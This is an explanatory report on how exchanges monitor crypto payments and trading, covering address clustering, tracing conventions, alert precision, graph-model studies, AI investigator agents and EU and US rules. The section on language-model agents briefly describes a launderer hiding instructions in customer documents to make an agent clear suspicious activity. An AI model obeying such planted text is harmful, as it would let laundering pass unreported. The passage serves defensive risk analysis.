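A bitcoin address is a string of characters with no name attached, and one person can have thousands of them. To score a wallet, the analysis company first has to work out which addresses belong to the same owner.

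The most common method relies on how bitcoin payments work. A payment uses up whole amounts left over from earlier payments, much as a shopper hands over whole banknotes and gets change. Suppose the wallet that paid Marek held 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 bitcoin at three addresses. It needed all three amounts to pay him 1 bitcoin, and each required a signature from a separate private key. People rarely share these keys, so under the multi-input rule the software treats all three addresses as belonging to one owner. Under a second rule, if the remaining 0.2 bitcoin (ignoring fees) goes to a new address that is used only once, the software treats it as change and adds that address to the group, or cluster.

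Clusters grow by chaining these links together. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) started with addresses tied to known crimes and used the multi-input rule to find 69 clusters linked to fraudulent trading schemes, with 1,563 addresses between them. Chaining also spreads errors. If one bad link joins a cluster of 1,000 addresses to another of 5,000, the software wrongly assigns all 6,000 to a single owner. A CoinJoin, a single transaction in which several strangers combine their payments to hide who paid whom, can create such a link. The 2023 study filtered out CoinJoins before clustering.

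Some newer methods try to reduce these errors. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes KeyLinker, which groups addresses only when they share a public key. It should never merge two owners by mistake, but it can't link the addresses of an owner who uses a new key each time. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the older rules and checks the clusters they produce with a graph neural network, a model that learns from the connections between things. The model gives each address a position based on its pattern of transactions. If a cluster contains two groups that lie far apart, the method marks the link between them as suspect.

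Analysis companies get names for clusters from court documents, leaked data, exchanges and their own small test purchases. They can also use websites where victims report addresses, although *Clean Up the Mess* (2024) is about the problem of polluted data in such services. A wrong name does more damage than a missing one. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that false or deliberately misplaced labels could bring suspicion on innocent people, or even lead to wrongful convictions.

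### Tracing money through other wallets

Criminals usually pass money from a darknet market through other wallets before sending it to an exchange, and it may mix with legitimate money along the way. Software can trace these payments forwards and backwards. *Watch Your Back* (Gomez, Moreno-Sanchez and Caballero, 2022) does this from the known addresses of a criminal campaign to find paths that connect it to outside parties. But once the money has mixed, nothing on the blockchain determines which coins are dirty, so the software has to follow a convention.

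Suppose the wallet that paid Marek received 1 bitcoin from the darknet market on Monday and 4 bitcoin from another exchange on Tuesday. It paid 1 bitcoin to Marek on Wednesday and the other 4 to someone else on Thursday. Proportional tracing treats each payment as one-fifth dirty, like the wallet's balance. First in, first out assumes that the money that arrived first leaves first, so it treats Marek's bitcoin as entirely dirty and the other 4 as clean.

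| Payment | Dirty share, proportional | Dirty share, first in, first out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bitcoin to Marek | 20% (0.2 bitcoin) | 100% (1 bitcoin) |
| 4 bitcoin to someone else | 20% (0.8 bitcoin) | 0% |

Both methods account for exactly 1 dirty bitcoin. At the scenario's 25% threshold, however, Marek's withdrawal raises an alert only under the non-proportional method. The later recipient looks entirely clean under that method, but slightly suspicious under the proportional one.

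In *Bitcoin Redux* (2018), Anderson, Shumailov and colleagues argued for tracing dirty money by first in, first out, a principle that English courts have applied to mixed bank accounts since Clayton's Case in 1816. It keeps the dirty money together, whereas proportional tracing spreads traces of it over more and more wallets until almost everyone has some. A launderer can evade a proportional threshold by adding enough clean money, or evade first in, first out by sending dirty money to a wallet that already holds clean coins and spending the clean coins first.

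Tracing usually has to stop when the money reaches an exchange. Exchanges pool their customers' coins, so the coins one customer withdraws were probably deposited by another. Only the exchange's internal records link a customer's deposits to that customer's withdrawals. To interpret its own 25% threshold, an exchange that buys wallet scores therefore needs to know which convention the supplier follows, how many transfers it traces and where it stops.

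### Tests of commercial attribution

Precision is the share of a system's positive results that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases it finds. Outsiders can rarely measure either for a commercial tracing tool, because they seldom know who owned the addresses.

*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared the labels of Chainalysis, the market leader, with records that police had seized from three illegal services. These were BestMixer, which mixed customers' coins, and the darknet markets Hansa and Wall Street Market. Accuracy ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, and false positives stayed below 0.5%. The researchers call the labels a reliable lower bound, meaning that most of what Chainalysis attributed to a service did belong to it but that a lot could be missing. Coverage also changed over time. This suggests that an exchange should take a named link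 to one of these services seriously, but that a clean result is much weaker evidence. Three services are a small sample, though, and when the researchers added a second supplier, they found that it was hard to generalise from one supplier's results.

The multi-input rule alone did worse when Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) tested it in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* on address records that European crypto firms had to hand over by law. On those addresses alone, the rule never merged two firms and recovered 71% of the address pairs that belonged together, but one large firm accounted for most of that success. When the researchers also counted the unlabelled addresses in the clusters, precision fell to 0.36 and recall to 0.44. The rule failed almost completely for some firms.

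The two results are compatible because Müller and colleagues tested a fixed rule on lawful firms, while Lubbertsen and colleagues tested a product that combines rules with other evidence, on criminal services that investigators had good reason to study closely. The low false-positive figure for one cannot be assumed to apply to the other.

An American court examined the same question in the case of Roman Sterlingov, whom prosecutors accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixing service. Government experts used Chainalysis's Reactor software to link more than 900,000 addresses to the service. According to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), Reactor combined the multi-input rule, behaviour patterns specific to particular services, and information from outside the blockchain, so the dispute was mostly about hand-built rules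 rather than machine learning.

The defence objected that nobody had peer-reviewed the software or established its error rate. Fortune (2024) reported that the defence's expert Jonelle Still, who worked for a rival tracing company, called the attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees the industry. The prosecution replied that investigators check the results every day, when exchanges answer subpoenas about their customers. It also said that a cooperating defendant had reviewed a set of clustered addresses and found 99.9146% of them correct.

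The judge admitted the evidence. He accepted that Reactor had no compiled error rate, but found that investigators could test its output by hand or with competing software, which produced similar but not identical results. The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024. The federal appeals court in Washington has since upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. His supporters still dispute the tracing. *Roman Sterlingov* (2026), a page campaigning for his pardon, cites a brief in which the analysis firm ChainArgos argued that the trial evidence relied on addresses outside Chainalysis's own Bitcoin Fog clusters.

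The critics have a fair point about error rates. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* quotes the official note to the 2023 version of the evidence rule, which advises judges to get an estimate of a method's error rate where possible. Subpoenas check only addresses that the software has already attributed, so a court can learn from them how often those attributions are correct (precision) but almost nothing about how many addresses the software missed (recall). Deuber, Ronge and Rückert (2022) note that techniques for analysing cryptocurrency data always carry a risk of false positives. However, the jury also had other evidence, such as forum posts and internet records, and the defence could cross-examine the experts. When an exchange blocks a customer's withdrawal because of the same software, the customer has neither protection, so the ruling gives little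 support to an exchange that acts on a wallet score alone.

### Why most alerts are false

A monitoring system's precision is the share of its alerts that are justified, and its recall is the share of truly suspicious transactions that it flags. Because suspicious transactions are rare, a system can have high recall and seldom flag an innocent transaction, yet still produce mostly false alerts.

Take 1,000,000 transactions, of which 0.45%, or 4,500, deserve a report. The system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

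| | Deserve a report | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 4,050 | 19,910 | 23,960 |
| No alert | 450 | 975,590 | 976,040 |
| Total | 4,500 | 995,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,050 of the 23,960 alerts are justified, about 17%. At twenty minutes per alert, analysts would spend roughly 8,000 hours reviewing them, including more than 6,600 hours on innocent transactions.

The 0.45% is the approximate share of Coinbase Europe's screened transactions that led to reports in 2023, according to the Central Bank of Ireland. This is a filing rate, and the true rate of crime is unknown. In 2024 the filing rate was 0.61%, which raises precision to about 22%. If only one transaction in a thousand were truly suspicious, precision would drop to 4%.

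Reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching more suspicious transactions does. If the system caught all 4,500 suspicious transactions, precision would rise only from 17% to 18%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent transactions instead of 2%, precision would reach 29%. An exchange could get a similar improvement by raising its thresholds, but it would miss more suspicious transactions.

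Coinbase Europe's records suggest that the share of justified alerts is far below 17% in some real scenarios. After faults in the five address-matching rules, the group had to rescreen about 30 million transactions. The corrected rules raised 255,125 alerts, which led to 2,708 reports, or one for every 94 alerts. One report can cover several transactions, so the share of justified alerts may have been higher than 1%. The figures also cover only five of the 21 rules and come from a review of old cases. Even so, a supervised model that could sort those alerts reliably would have saved analysts a lot of work.

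### Weak labels and changing methods

A supervised model needs correctly labeled past cases to learn to sort alerts, and monitoring rarely provides them. A report expresses only a suspicion. The authorities may never investigate it, and if they do, they seldom tell the exchange what they found. The Central Bank of Ireland could not say whether any transaction in the 2,708 reports had involved a criminal offence. Analysts may also report doubtful cases because a regulator is more likely to punish a missing report than an unnecessary one.

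Cases without alerts are a bigger problem. In the example above, nobody would look at the 450 suspicious transactions that the system missed, and a developer who treated every unreported transaction as innocent would train the next model to miss them too. To estimate the system's recall, the exchange has to examine a sample of transactions that raised no alert, because the alerts don't include the missed cases.

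Some illicit transactions are identified only later. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) put illicit volume for 2023 at $46.1 billion, compared with the $24.2 billion the company had estimated for the same year in its previous report. Much of the increase came from criminal organisations whose addresses it had identified in the meantime. Almost half of the known illicit volume had therefore not been labelled as illicit at first. An exchange that scores a wallet only on the day of the payment will miss this later information. If it rescores old transactions, it will find suspicious customers whose money left long ago.

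Launderers also change their methods in response to monitoring. When exchanges began to flag coins from well-known mixing services, criminals could swap the coins for another cryptocurrency or move them to another blockchain, where the original trail is harder to follow. A model trained on last year's laundering has no examples of the new route. Its measured precision can stay acceptable for months because it still catches criminals who have not adapted.

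### Studies of graph models

Money laundering involves chains of payments, so researchers have tried models that learn from a network of transactions instead of evaluating each transaction alone. The results are mixed and depend heavily on whether the data are real.

*Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Domeniconi and colleagues, 2019) is an early study that is still a useful benchmark. It released a set of 203,769 real bitcoin transactions, of which the analysis company Elliptic had labelled 4,545 illicit and 42,019 licit and left the rest unlabelled. The researchers trained models on the earlier transactions and tested them on the later ones. Their basic graph network had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.51. A random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, did better, with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.67. Its input features already summarised each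 transaction's neighbours, so the structure of the transaction network still helped.

All the models did badly after a large darknet market closed during the test period. Retraining the random forest after each period did not solve the problem, even though it used correct labels that an exchange would not have had so quickly. The precision figures are also higher than an exchange should expect, because about one in ten labelled transactions was illicit, more than twenty times the 0.45% in the example above.

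Bellei, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The Shape of Money Laundering*, used a model to look for suspicious groups of connected wallets. They had about 122,000 labelled groups in a network of 49 million clusters. They also checked with an exchange 52 payment chains that the model had flagged and that ended in deposits there. The exchange had already linked the recipients of 14 of these chains (27%) to money laundering, while fewer than one in 10,000 of its accounts normally carried such a flag. This is strong evidence that the model detects a real signal. The other 38 chains could be false alarms or laundering that the exchange had missed, and the check could not show which.

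Other studies use synthetic data from programs that simulate both ordinary customers and launderers. This solves the label problem, since every simulated launderer can be labelled. In *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs*, Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues (2024) adapted graph networks to handle repeated payments and their direction. On simulated bank payments from IBM, their changes raised a standard network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 30%. The changes also improved results on real data about Ethereum phishing, which makes the finding more convincing. But simulated launderers follow patterns the programmers already knew about, so high recall on them is no evidence that a model would find a new scheme.

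Figures from live use are scarcer and mostly concern banks. In 2023 Google said that HSBC had used its machine-learning product to find two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity with 60% fewer alerts. If so, the bank improved precision without simply raising its thresholds. However, the bank's own staff decided what counted as confirmed, and the announcement did not estimate how much suspicious activity the system missed. An exchange would also have different customers and far more blockchain data.

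### Language-model agents as investigators

An AI agent could do much of the work on Marek's alert. It could retrieve his payment history, look up the wallets, compare his advertisement with his messages, and draft either a closing note or a report. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for drafting suspicious activity reports. Separate agents plan the work, identify the likely type of crime, gather outside information and check the draft, while a human investigator stays in charge.

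Such a system can save time on writing, which takes up a large part of an investigator's day. There is much less evidence about its judgement, and exchanges have published little about how often an agent clears a customer whom a careful investigator would report. Testing an agent on old alerts mainly measures whether it agrees with the analysts who closed them, whose decisions are the weak labels described above. A better test would have experienced investigators review a random set of live alerts without seeing the agent's conclusions, then compare their conclusions with the agent's, including on alerts it recommended closing.

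Unlike fixed rules, agents can also be misled by instructions hidden in text that customers supply. A launderer could put such instructions in a document to make the agent treat suspicious activity as legitimate. The damage is limited if the agent only drafts notes for an analyst, but if it can close alerts by itself, one successful trick might work on hundreds of accounts before anyone notices.

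### What the law requires of a monitoring system

European and American monitoring laws mostly let the exchange choose its technology. They require it to look for suspicious activity, examine what it finds and report its suspicions, whether it uses fixed rules, machine learning or manual review. None of the main laws sets a minimum recall or a maximum rate of false alarms.

The Irish law that applied to Coinbase Europe is typical. An exchange must examine, as far as possible, the background and purpose of transactions that are complex, unusually large, unusual in pattern or without an apparent economic or lawful purpose. It must also have internal controls to prevent and detect money laundering, take additional measures where the risk is higher, and report suspicions without delay. An exchange may outsource the monitoring software to another company in its group, as Coinbase Europe did, but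 it remains responsible for the result.

A single set of EU rules, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), will soon replace much of this national law. It applies from 10 July 2027, as Mondaq's *AMLR Ahead* (2026) notes. The regulation describes crypto firms as exposed to new channels for illicit money but also well placed to detect them. Article 26 requires exchanges to monitor customers and their transactions continuously. A customer's risk score also determines how often the exchange must update its information on them, which is at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for others. If a model wrongly scores a customer as lower-risk, the exchange may not have to update that customer's information for up to five years.

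Article 69 requires an exchange to report suspicions on its own initiative, whatever the amount. In general, it must also hold a suspicious transaction until it has reported it and either followed the financial intelligence unit's instructions or waited three working days without receiving any. An alert alone does not oblige the exchange to stop Marek's withdrawal, but a suspicion does, so the exchange has a reason to investigate alerts quickly, before the coins leave. Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA consults on draft ITS on the format for reporting suspicions* (2026) reports that AMLA, the new EU anti-money-laundering authority, proposed a common reporting format in July. This could also make training labels more consistent across countries, although the labels would still record suspicions rather than confirmed laundering.

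AMLA is also writing guidelines on how to monitor business relationships. AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) divides the draft into general principles, a guideline on keeping customer information up to date, and another on monitoring transactions and activity. The draft covers both manual and automated controls, according to A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026). It also provides for reviews when something about a customer changes, which suits software that can recalculate a score after every transaction. The consultation closed on 3 September. According to PayTechLaw's *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships* (2026), the final version was expected in the last quarter of the year.

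More monitoring also means collecting more data about people who have done nothing wrong. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, commented on the draft's treatment of IP addresses, device location and automated systems. IP addresses and device location help an exchange notice a stolen account or a customer in a sanctioned country, but they also reveal where ordinary customers live and travel. A separate article of the new regulation requires human intervention in some automated decisions about customers.

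In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) treats most crypto exchanges that hold customers' money as money transmitters. Its programme rule requires them to have a written programme reasonably designed to prevent money laundering, with internal controls, a compliance officer, training and independent review. Under the rule, which predates modern machine learning, businesses with automated data systems should integrate their compliance procedures with those systems. An exchange must normally report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more within 30 days of first detecting grounds for suspicion. In 2024, FinCEN proposed rewriting its programme rules to expressly require effective, risk-based programmes built on a risk assessment.

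New York's rules are again more detailed than federal law. Part 504 covers banks and licensed money transmitters, which include several crypto exchanges. These firms must base their monitoring, whether manual or automated, on a risk assessment and match their scenarios and thresholds to those risks. They must identify every data source the system uses and check that the data arrive complete and accurate. They must also document the assumptions behind each scenario and keep reviewing whether the scenarios, thresholds and settings are still relevant.

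For Marek's withdrawal, Part 504 would require the exchange to justify the 25% threshold and show that the wallet data reached the scenario. It would not specify which tracing convention to use, even though that choice determined whether there was an alert.

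## Surveillance of trading for market abuse

Market surveillance covers how customers place, change and cancel orders, while transaction monitoring follows money into and out of an exchange. An exchange has good data for surveillance because its systems record every order to a fraction of a second. But market-abuse law often depends on what a trader intended or knew, which order records don't contain.

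### Spoofing, wash trading and insider dealing

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone trades against them. The orders give a false impression of demand or supply, and the spoofer profits when other traders react. In fast electronic markets, honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so a cancellation alone is weak evidence of spoofing.

Wash trading, or trading with oneself, is easy to detect when both orders come from one account but much harder to detect when the trader uses accounts in friends' names.

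Insider dealing means trading on important information that the public does not have. American law generally also requires a breach of duty, for example to an employer. An insider's trade can look like any other until the news comes out, so a surveillance system has to look back at who traded beforehand, and someone then has to find out what those people could have known.

### One spoofing sequence

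A surveillance system uses the order book, which lists the buy and sell orders waiting for a match. Each entry in the exchange's log gives the time, the trader's identifier, the price, the number of shares and whether the trader placed, changed or cancelled the order.

Suppose the highest bid for shares in Larch, an invented company, is €20.00 and the lowest offer is €20.05. The order book shows 10,000 shares on each side. A trader called Ines wants to sell 1,000 shares for more than €20.00.

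| Time | What happens | Buy orders as a share of the book |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | Ines offers 1,000 shares at €20.04 | 48% |
| 10:00:01.0 | She places three buy orders for 8,000 shares each, just below €20.00 | 76% |
| 10:00:02.5 | Another trader expects a rise and buys her 1,000 shares | 77% |
| 10:00:02.8 | She cancels all three buy orders | 50% |

Ines has made €40 more than she would have by selling at €20.00. If she does this fifty times a day, she makes an extra €2,000, and the repetition may be the best evidence against her.

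A threshold rule could raise an alert if a trader cancels at least 90% of a group of orders within three seconds of trading on the other side, and those orders were at least ten times as large as the trade. Ines cancelled all her orders 0.3 seconds after her trade, and they were 24 times as large as the trade, so the rule would raise an alert. The analyst can see which conditions she met.

An anomaly model, fitted to several months of ordinary trading, would compare the whole sequence with what similar traders do. It might measure how far the large orders were from the best price, how much they unbalanced the order book and how often Ines trades this way. In this example, it scores the sequence from 0 to 1 and raises an alert above 0.95. The table also includes a market maker, a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell and has to keep moving its orders as prices change.

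| Behaviour | Threshold rule | Anomaly model |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's original sequence | Alert | 0.98, alert |
| Ines waits four seconds before cancelling | No alert | 0.96, alert |
| A market maker sells 1,000 shares and moves buy orders for 24,000 | Alert | 0.60, no alert |
| The market maker does the same after surprising news | Alert | 0.97, alert |

The model does better here because the scores were invented on the assumption that its training data were good. If several traders had spoofed Larch throughout those months, the model might have learned to treat spoofing as normal. Both systems would probably miss Ines if she sold through one account and placed the large orders through another, unless the exchange had linked the accounts.

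Neither system can establish what Ines intended. In 2015 Michael Coscia became the first trader convicted of spoofing by an American jury, and order data formed only part of the case. On one exchange, traders filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. A surveillance model could have found that difference, but only an investigation could have produced the testimony of the programmer who wrote Coscia's trading software, who said the large orders were meant as a decoy.

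### Deployments and detection studies

Several exchanges have announced machine-learning systems for surveillance. Japan Exchange Group began using software from NEC and Hitachi in 2018 to make initial checks for possible manipulation, and left detailed investigations to its staff. In 2019 Nasdaq added deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to the surveillance of its American stock market. Its analysts were then reviewing about 750,000 alerts a year. Nasdaq later tested a language model that gathers background information for investigations, and analysts who used it estimated that it cut the time they needed by about a third. None of these exchanges has published the share of real manipulation that its system catches.

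Academic studies give more figures, but few use confirmed cases of abuse. Timothée Fabre and Damien Challet trained a neural network on crypto order books to predict how new orders move the price. They then calculated whether a spoofer could expect to profit from each order. In four days of data from December 2024, 31% of large orders could have been profitable for a spoofer. They did not establish how many of these orders came from spoofers, so an exchange that flagged every such order would investigate many honest traders.

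Lin William Cong and colleagues looked for wash trading with statistical tests instead of machine learning. In genuine trading, people favour round numbers, and the first digits of trade sizes follow a known distribution. By measuring departures from these patterns, the researchers estimated in 2023 that wash trades made up more than 70% of reported volume on unregulated crypto exchanges. This method can show that an exchange's reported volume is implausible, but it can't identify the traders responsible.

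Krishna Neupane and Igor Griva reported in 2024 that their best model for detecting insider dealing classified 96.43% of transactions correctly. They selected the transactions and labelled them partly by hand, and the sample contained a far higher share of unlawful trades than a live market would. As with money-laundering alerts, precision would be much lower where abuse is rare.

Court judgments would make better labels, but they cover only offenders who were caught, so a model trained on them would learn to recognise careless insiders. Vinay Patel and Tālis Putniņš estimated that insiders trade before about one in five takeovers and that there is at least four times as much insider dealing as prosecutors pursue.

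### What European law requires

The main European rule on surveillance systems is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957*, which covers stock and derivatives exchanges as well as brokers. Its duties apply equally to systems that use fixed rules and those that use machine-learning models, although it does not mention machine learning.

The regulation is still in force in the EU, and Britain kept it after leaving. As of September 2026, the UK government's online copy of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) has the same duties in Article 3. That copy refers to the "competent authority" and carries a warning that it may omit amendments by the regulator. The version in the regulator's handbook, FCA's *Article 3 Prevention, monitoring and detection* (2016), names the Financial Conduct Authority instead and limits the duties on exchanges to UK venues.

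Under Article 3, an exchange's systems must allow it to analyse, "individually and comparatively", every transaction and every order that a trader places, changes or cancels, including orders that the exchange rejects. An exchange that analysed only completed trades would see Ines make one ordinary sale. Analysing each order separately would also show her three large buy orders, which led to no purchases, but the exchange must compare them with the sale to detect the pattern.

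The systems must also raise alerts about activity that needs further analysis. An exchange must use software to a degree that suits its size and business, including software that can replay the order book and handle algorithmic trading. An investigator could replay the book to see it as other traders saw it at a given moment, and the exchange could replay old trading days to test a new model. If the regulator asks, the exchange must show that its systems are proportionate and disclose how automated they are. The regulator can therefore ask about a model even though the regulation has no separate rules for models.

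Someone has to assess each alert before it is reported to the regulator, and send a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) without delay once there is a reasonable suspicion. The regulation's introduction expressly rejects reporting every alert. A STOR must be based on facts and analysis, so a report on Ines should rest on the sequence of orders behind the score of 0.98, not on the score alone. The exchange must not let the trader find out about the report.

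For five years, the exchange must keep its analysis of the suspicious orders and transactions it examined, together with its reasons for reporting or not reporting them. According to the regulation's introduction, the unreported cases help exchanges improve their systems and notice repeated behaviour. One €40 gain might not justify a STOR, but an analyst who could look up forty earlier cases involving the same trader would probably reach a different conclusion.

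### What "human analysis" leaves open

Article 3 requires "an appropriate level of human analysis" in detecting abuse and, for exchanges, in preventing it. The regulation does not define this level. Its introduction refers to "appropriately trained staff", and Article 4 requires regular training, but neither specifies how many alerts a person must read or whether a model may close one.

On a strict reading of the regulation, a person has to look at every alert. The regulation describes alerts as indicating activity that requires further analysis, and analysis by the same software would add little. On a looser reading, it is enough for people to set thresholds, check samples and investigate the most serious cases. The word "appropriate" supports the looser reading, since the regulation generally adjusts its demands to the size and nature of the business.

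An exchange can make the two readings lead to the same result by choosing its definitions carefully. Suppose its fixed rules flag 10,000 sequences of orders a month and a model discards 9,700 of them before anyone looks. People have reviewed all the alerts if only the remaining 300 count as alerts, but just 3% of them if all 10,000 do. The regulation does not make clear at which stage a signal becomes an alert.

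The record-keeping duty has a similar gap, because it covers cases that the exchange has "examined". An exchange could argue that nobody examined the 9,700 discarded sequences, so it need not record reasons for dropping them. That would defeat the purpose of the records, since those sequences could include a series of small, similar gains. A cautious exchange would save each discarded sequence with its score and have an analyst check a random sample.

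According to the introduction, systems should also produce alerts "in line with predefined parameters". This wording is a weak argument against using anomaly models. It suits a threshold rule better, because an anomaly model derives most of its criteria from data, but the exchange still sets the model's cut-off in advance, and an introduction explains a regulation without creating duties. The regulation also sets no minimum recall, so an exchange could meet all the procedural duties with a system that misses a lot of abuse.

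### Whether an exchange may delegate detection

Article 3 allows "a person professionally arranging or executing transactions", such as a broker, to have another company in the same group monitor for abuse and identify suspicious trades. Such a person can also hire an outside provider to analyse data and generate alerts, but must keep enough expertise to judge the provider's work and have direct access to all relevant information about the analysis. In either case, the person who delegates remains fully responsible.

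These provisions of Article 3 do not mention exchange operators. Other parts of the article name them where they are covered, so the omission looks deliberate. The British version has the same omission. However, the article does not forbid exchanges to delegate, and separate EU rules allow trading venues to outsource operational functions if they remain responsible for those functions. An exchange that wants to outsource detection should therefore rely on those rules, not on Article 3.

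An exchange that buys surveillance software and runs it with its own staff is not delegating the work. It is less clear whether the exchange is delegating if the vendor hosts a machine-learning model, retrains it and sends the exchange finished alerts. That is very close to the data analysis and alert generation that brokers may delegate. The exchange should probably insist on the same access to information as a broker, because otherwise it might be unable to explain to the regulator why Ines's sequence scored 0.98 and a similar one did not.

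### Crypto and American exchanges

Article 92 of MiCA requires anyone who professionally arranges or executes crypto transactions to have effective systems for preventing and detecting market abuse, and to report reasonable suspicions without delay. Technical standards from 2025 adapt much of the older regulation to crypto, including its provisions on order-book replay and human analysis. Article 92 has no separate category for exchange operators, so it avoids the older regulation's problem with delegation.

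MiCA also requires reports of suspicious activity in how a blockchain operates. Operators of the computers that add transactions to a blockchain can sometimes choose the order of those transactions, and an operator could profit by putting its own trade ahead of a customer's. An exchange's order book doesn't record this, so a crypto exchange needs blockchain data as well as its own records to detect it.

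American stock exchanges have a broader duty, specified in less technical detail. Federal law requires an exchange to enforce its own rules and securities law against its members, and to have the capacity to do so. When the SEC created the consolidated audit trail, a shared record of orders across American markets, in 2012, it required exchanges to design surveillance that uses the data but did not prescribe a type of software. Many exchanges pay FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers, to do much of their surveillance, but they remain responsible for enforcement.

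The CFTC's rules for derivatives exchanges, set out in eCFR's *Compliance With Rules* (2012), are more specific. An exchange must have an automated surveillance system that loads each day's orders and trades within 24 hours of the end of trading. The system must be able to flag particular trading patterns and anomalies, calculate traders' gains and losses, and reconstruct the sequence of events. Either fixed rules or a machine-learning model could meet these requirements. The exchange must also monitor trading in real time for disorder, and under CFTC guidance reproduced by CustomsMobile, this should include monitoring for abnormal price movements and unusual volumes.

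The CFTC's rules assign the investigation to compliance staff, although they have no phrase like "human analysis". Staff must open an investigation when there is a reasonable basis for thinking that someone may have broken a rule, and normally finish it within twelve months. They must write a report with the facts, their analysis and their conclusions, even if they find no violation. An alert that does not meet the "reasonable basis" standard needs no report, so a model that filters alerts could still leave many cases without written reasons.

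| Rules | System | Role of people | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK, Regulation 2016/957 | Proportionate software with order-book replay | "Appropriate level of human analysis" | Reasons for reporting or not, for five years |
| EU, MiCA Article 92 | Similar, and covers how the blockchain works | Human analysis, under the technical standards | Similar to Regulation 2016/957 |
| American stock exchanges | Capacity to enforce the rules | Not specified | General duty to keep documents |
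| American derivatives exchanges | Automated, with each day's data loaded within 24 hours | Compliance staff investigate | Written report on every investigation |

A derivatives exchange can also use another registered body to provide surveillance. The exchange itself must still decide whether to cancel trades, bring disciplinary charges or exclude traders as a punishment. Whenever it departs from the provider's recommendation, it must record both the provider's reasons and its own. The rule concerns organisations, but an exchange could usefully keep the same kind of record when it departs from a model's recommendation.

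### Prediction markets

Prediction markets, which sell contracts that usually pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, have put the CFTC's rules under pressure. A prediction market that offers swaps or futures to the general public must register as a designated contract market, the same category as a traditional derivatives exchange (CFTC, 2026). In *AI surveillance tool brings prediction markets under compliance watch*, Cohen (2026) uses Pew Research Center data to report that monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket, the best-known platforms, rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July.

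In March 2026 the CFTC's staff issued an advisory on prediction markets. According to Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026), the advisory created no new rules but reminded exchanges of their existing duties on manipulation, surveillance and customer protection. The surveillance rules that apply to wheat futures therefore also apply to prediction markets, including bets on what a president will say.

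Insider dealing is particularly hard to detect in prediction markets, because a very small group may know the outcome in advance or even control it. Katten's *Know the Outcome?* (2026) describes two such cases in which Kalshi disciplined traders. The CFTC's enforcement staff publicised both in February. One involved an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast, and Kalshi said its system had detected his near-perfect record of betting on unlikely outcomes. Such a record is a good signal, but it takes several bets to build up, so an insider who bets once may just look lucky.

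A more serious case followed in July. Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches* reports suspicious trades that appear to have earned a federally employed teleprompter operator about $90,000. Reuters' *Kalshi suspends Trump speech wagers on US regulatory order* (2026) reports that Kalshi's surveillance system had flagged suspected insider dealing in these markets to the CFTC. If so, the exchange did what the rules require, though apparently too late to stop the profit. The case does not show how many other insiders the system missed.

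In November the CFTC went further. It stayed the listing of contracts on words that President Trump might say, pending a review of Kalshi's certification that the contracts complied with the law, and Kalshi paused trading in them (EconoTimes' *Kalshi Pauses Trump Word Markets as CFTC Stays Listings* (2026)). A stay is a sensible response when the problem lies in the contract. Surveillance can catch some of the people who trade after seeing a speech in advance, but it can't remove their advantage.

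The CFTC also wants to give surveillance systems better data. In June it proposed that exchanges collect the employer and occupation of everyone who trades standard event contracts, according to Breen's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*. Traditional derivatives exchanges had less need for this information because most orders came through intermediaries with their own reporting duties, whereas many people trade directly on prediction markets. Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets* adds that exchanges would also have to record anyone with a financial interest of 10% or more in an account, and keep the information for at least five years after the contract ends.

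With this information, a simple rule could have flagged a White House employee who bet on the president's speeches. But an insider could still lie about his job or ask a relative to place the bet, and the exchange would hold sensitive information about many honest customers. Kalshi had already announced employment checks for selected high-risk markets. This narrower approach would collect less data, but the exchange would have to predict where insiders will trade.

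People also have to investigate whatever the software finds. Haque (2026) reports in *Hard day's night* that Kalshi's head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, wants technology that can handle up to 40 insider-dealing cases at a time. The CFTC's rules require an exchange to review its compliance staff's workload every year and take account of rising volume, so an exchange with better software would still have to hire more investigators if cases piled up.

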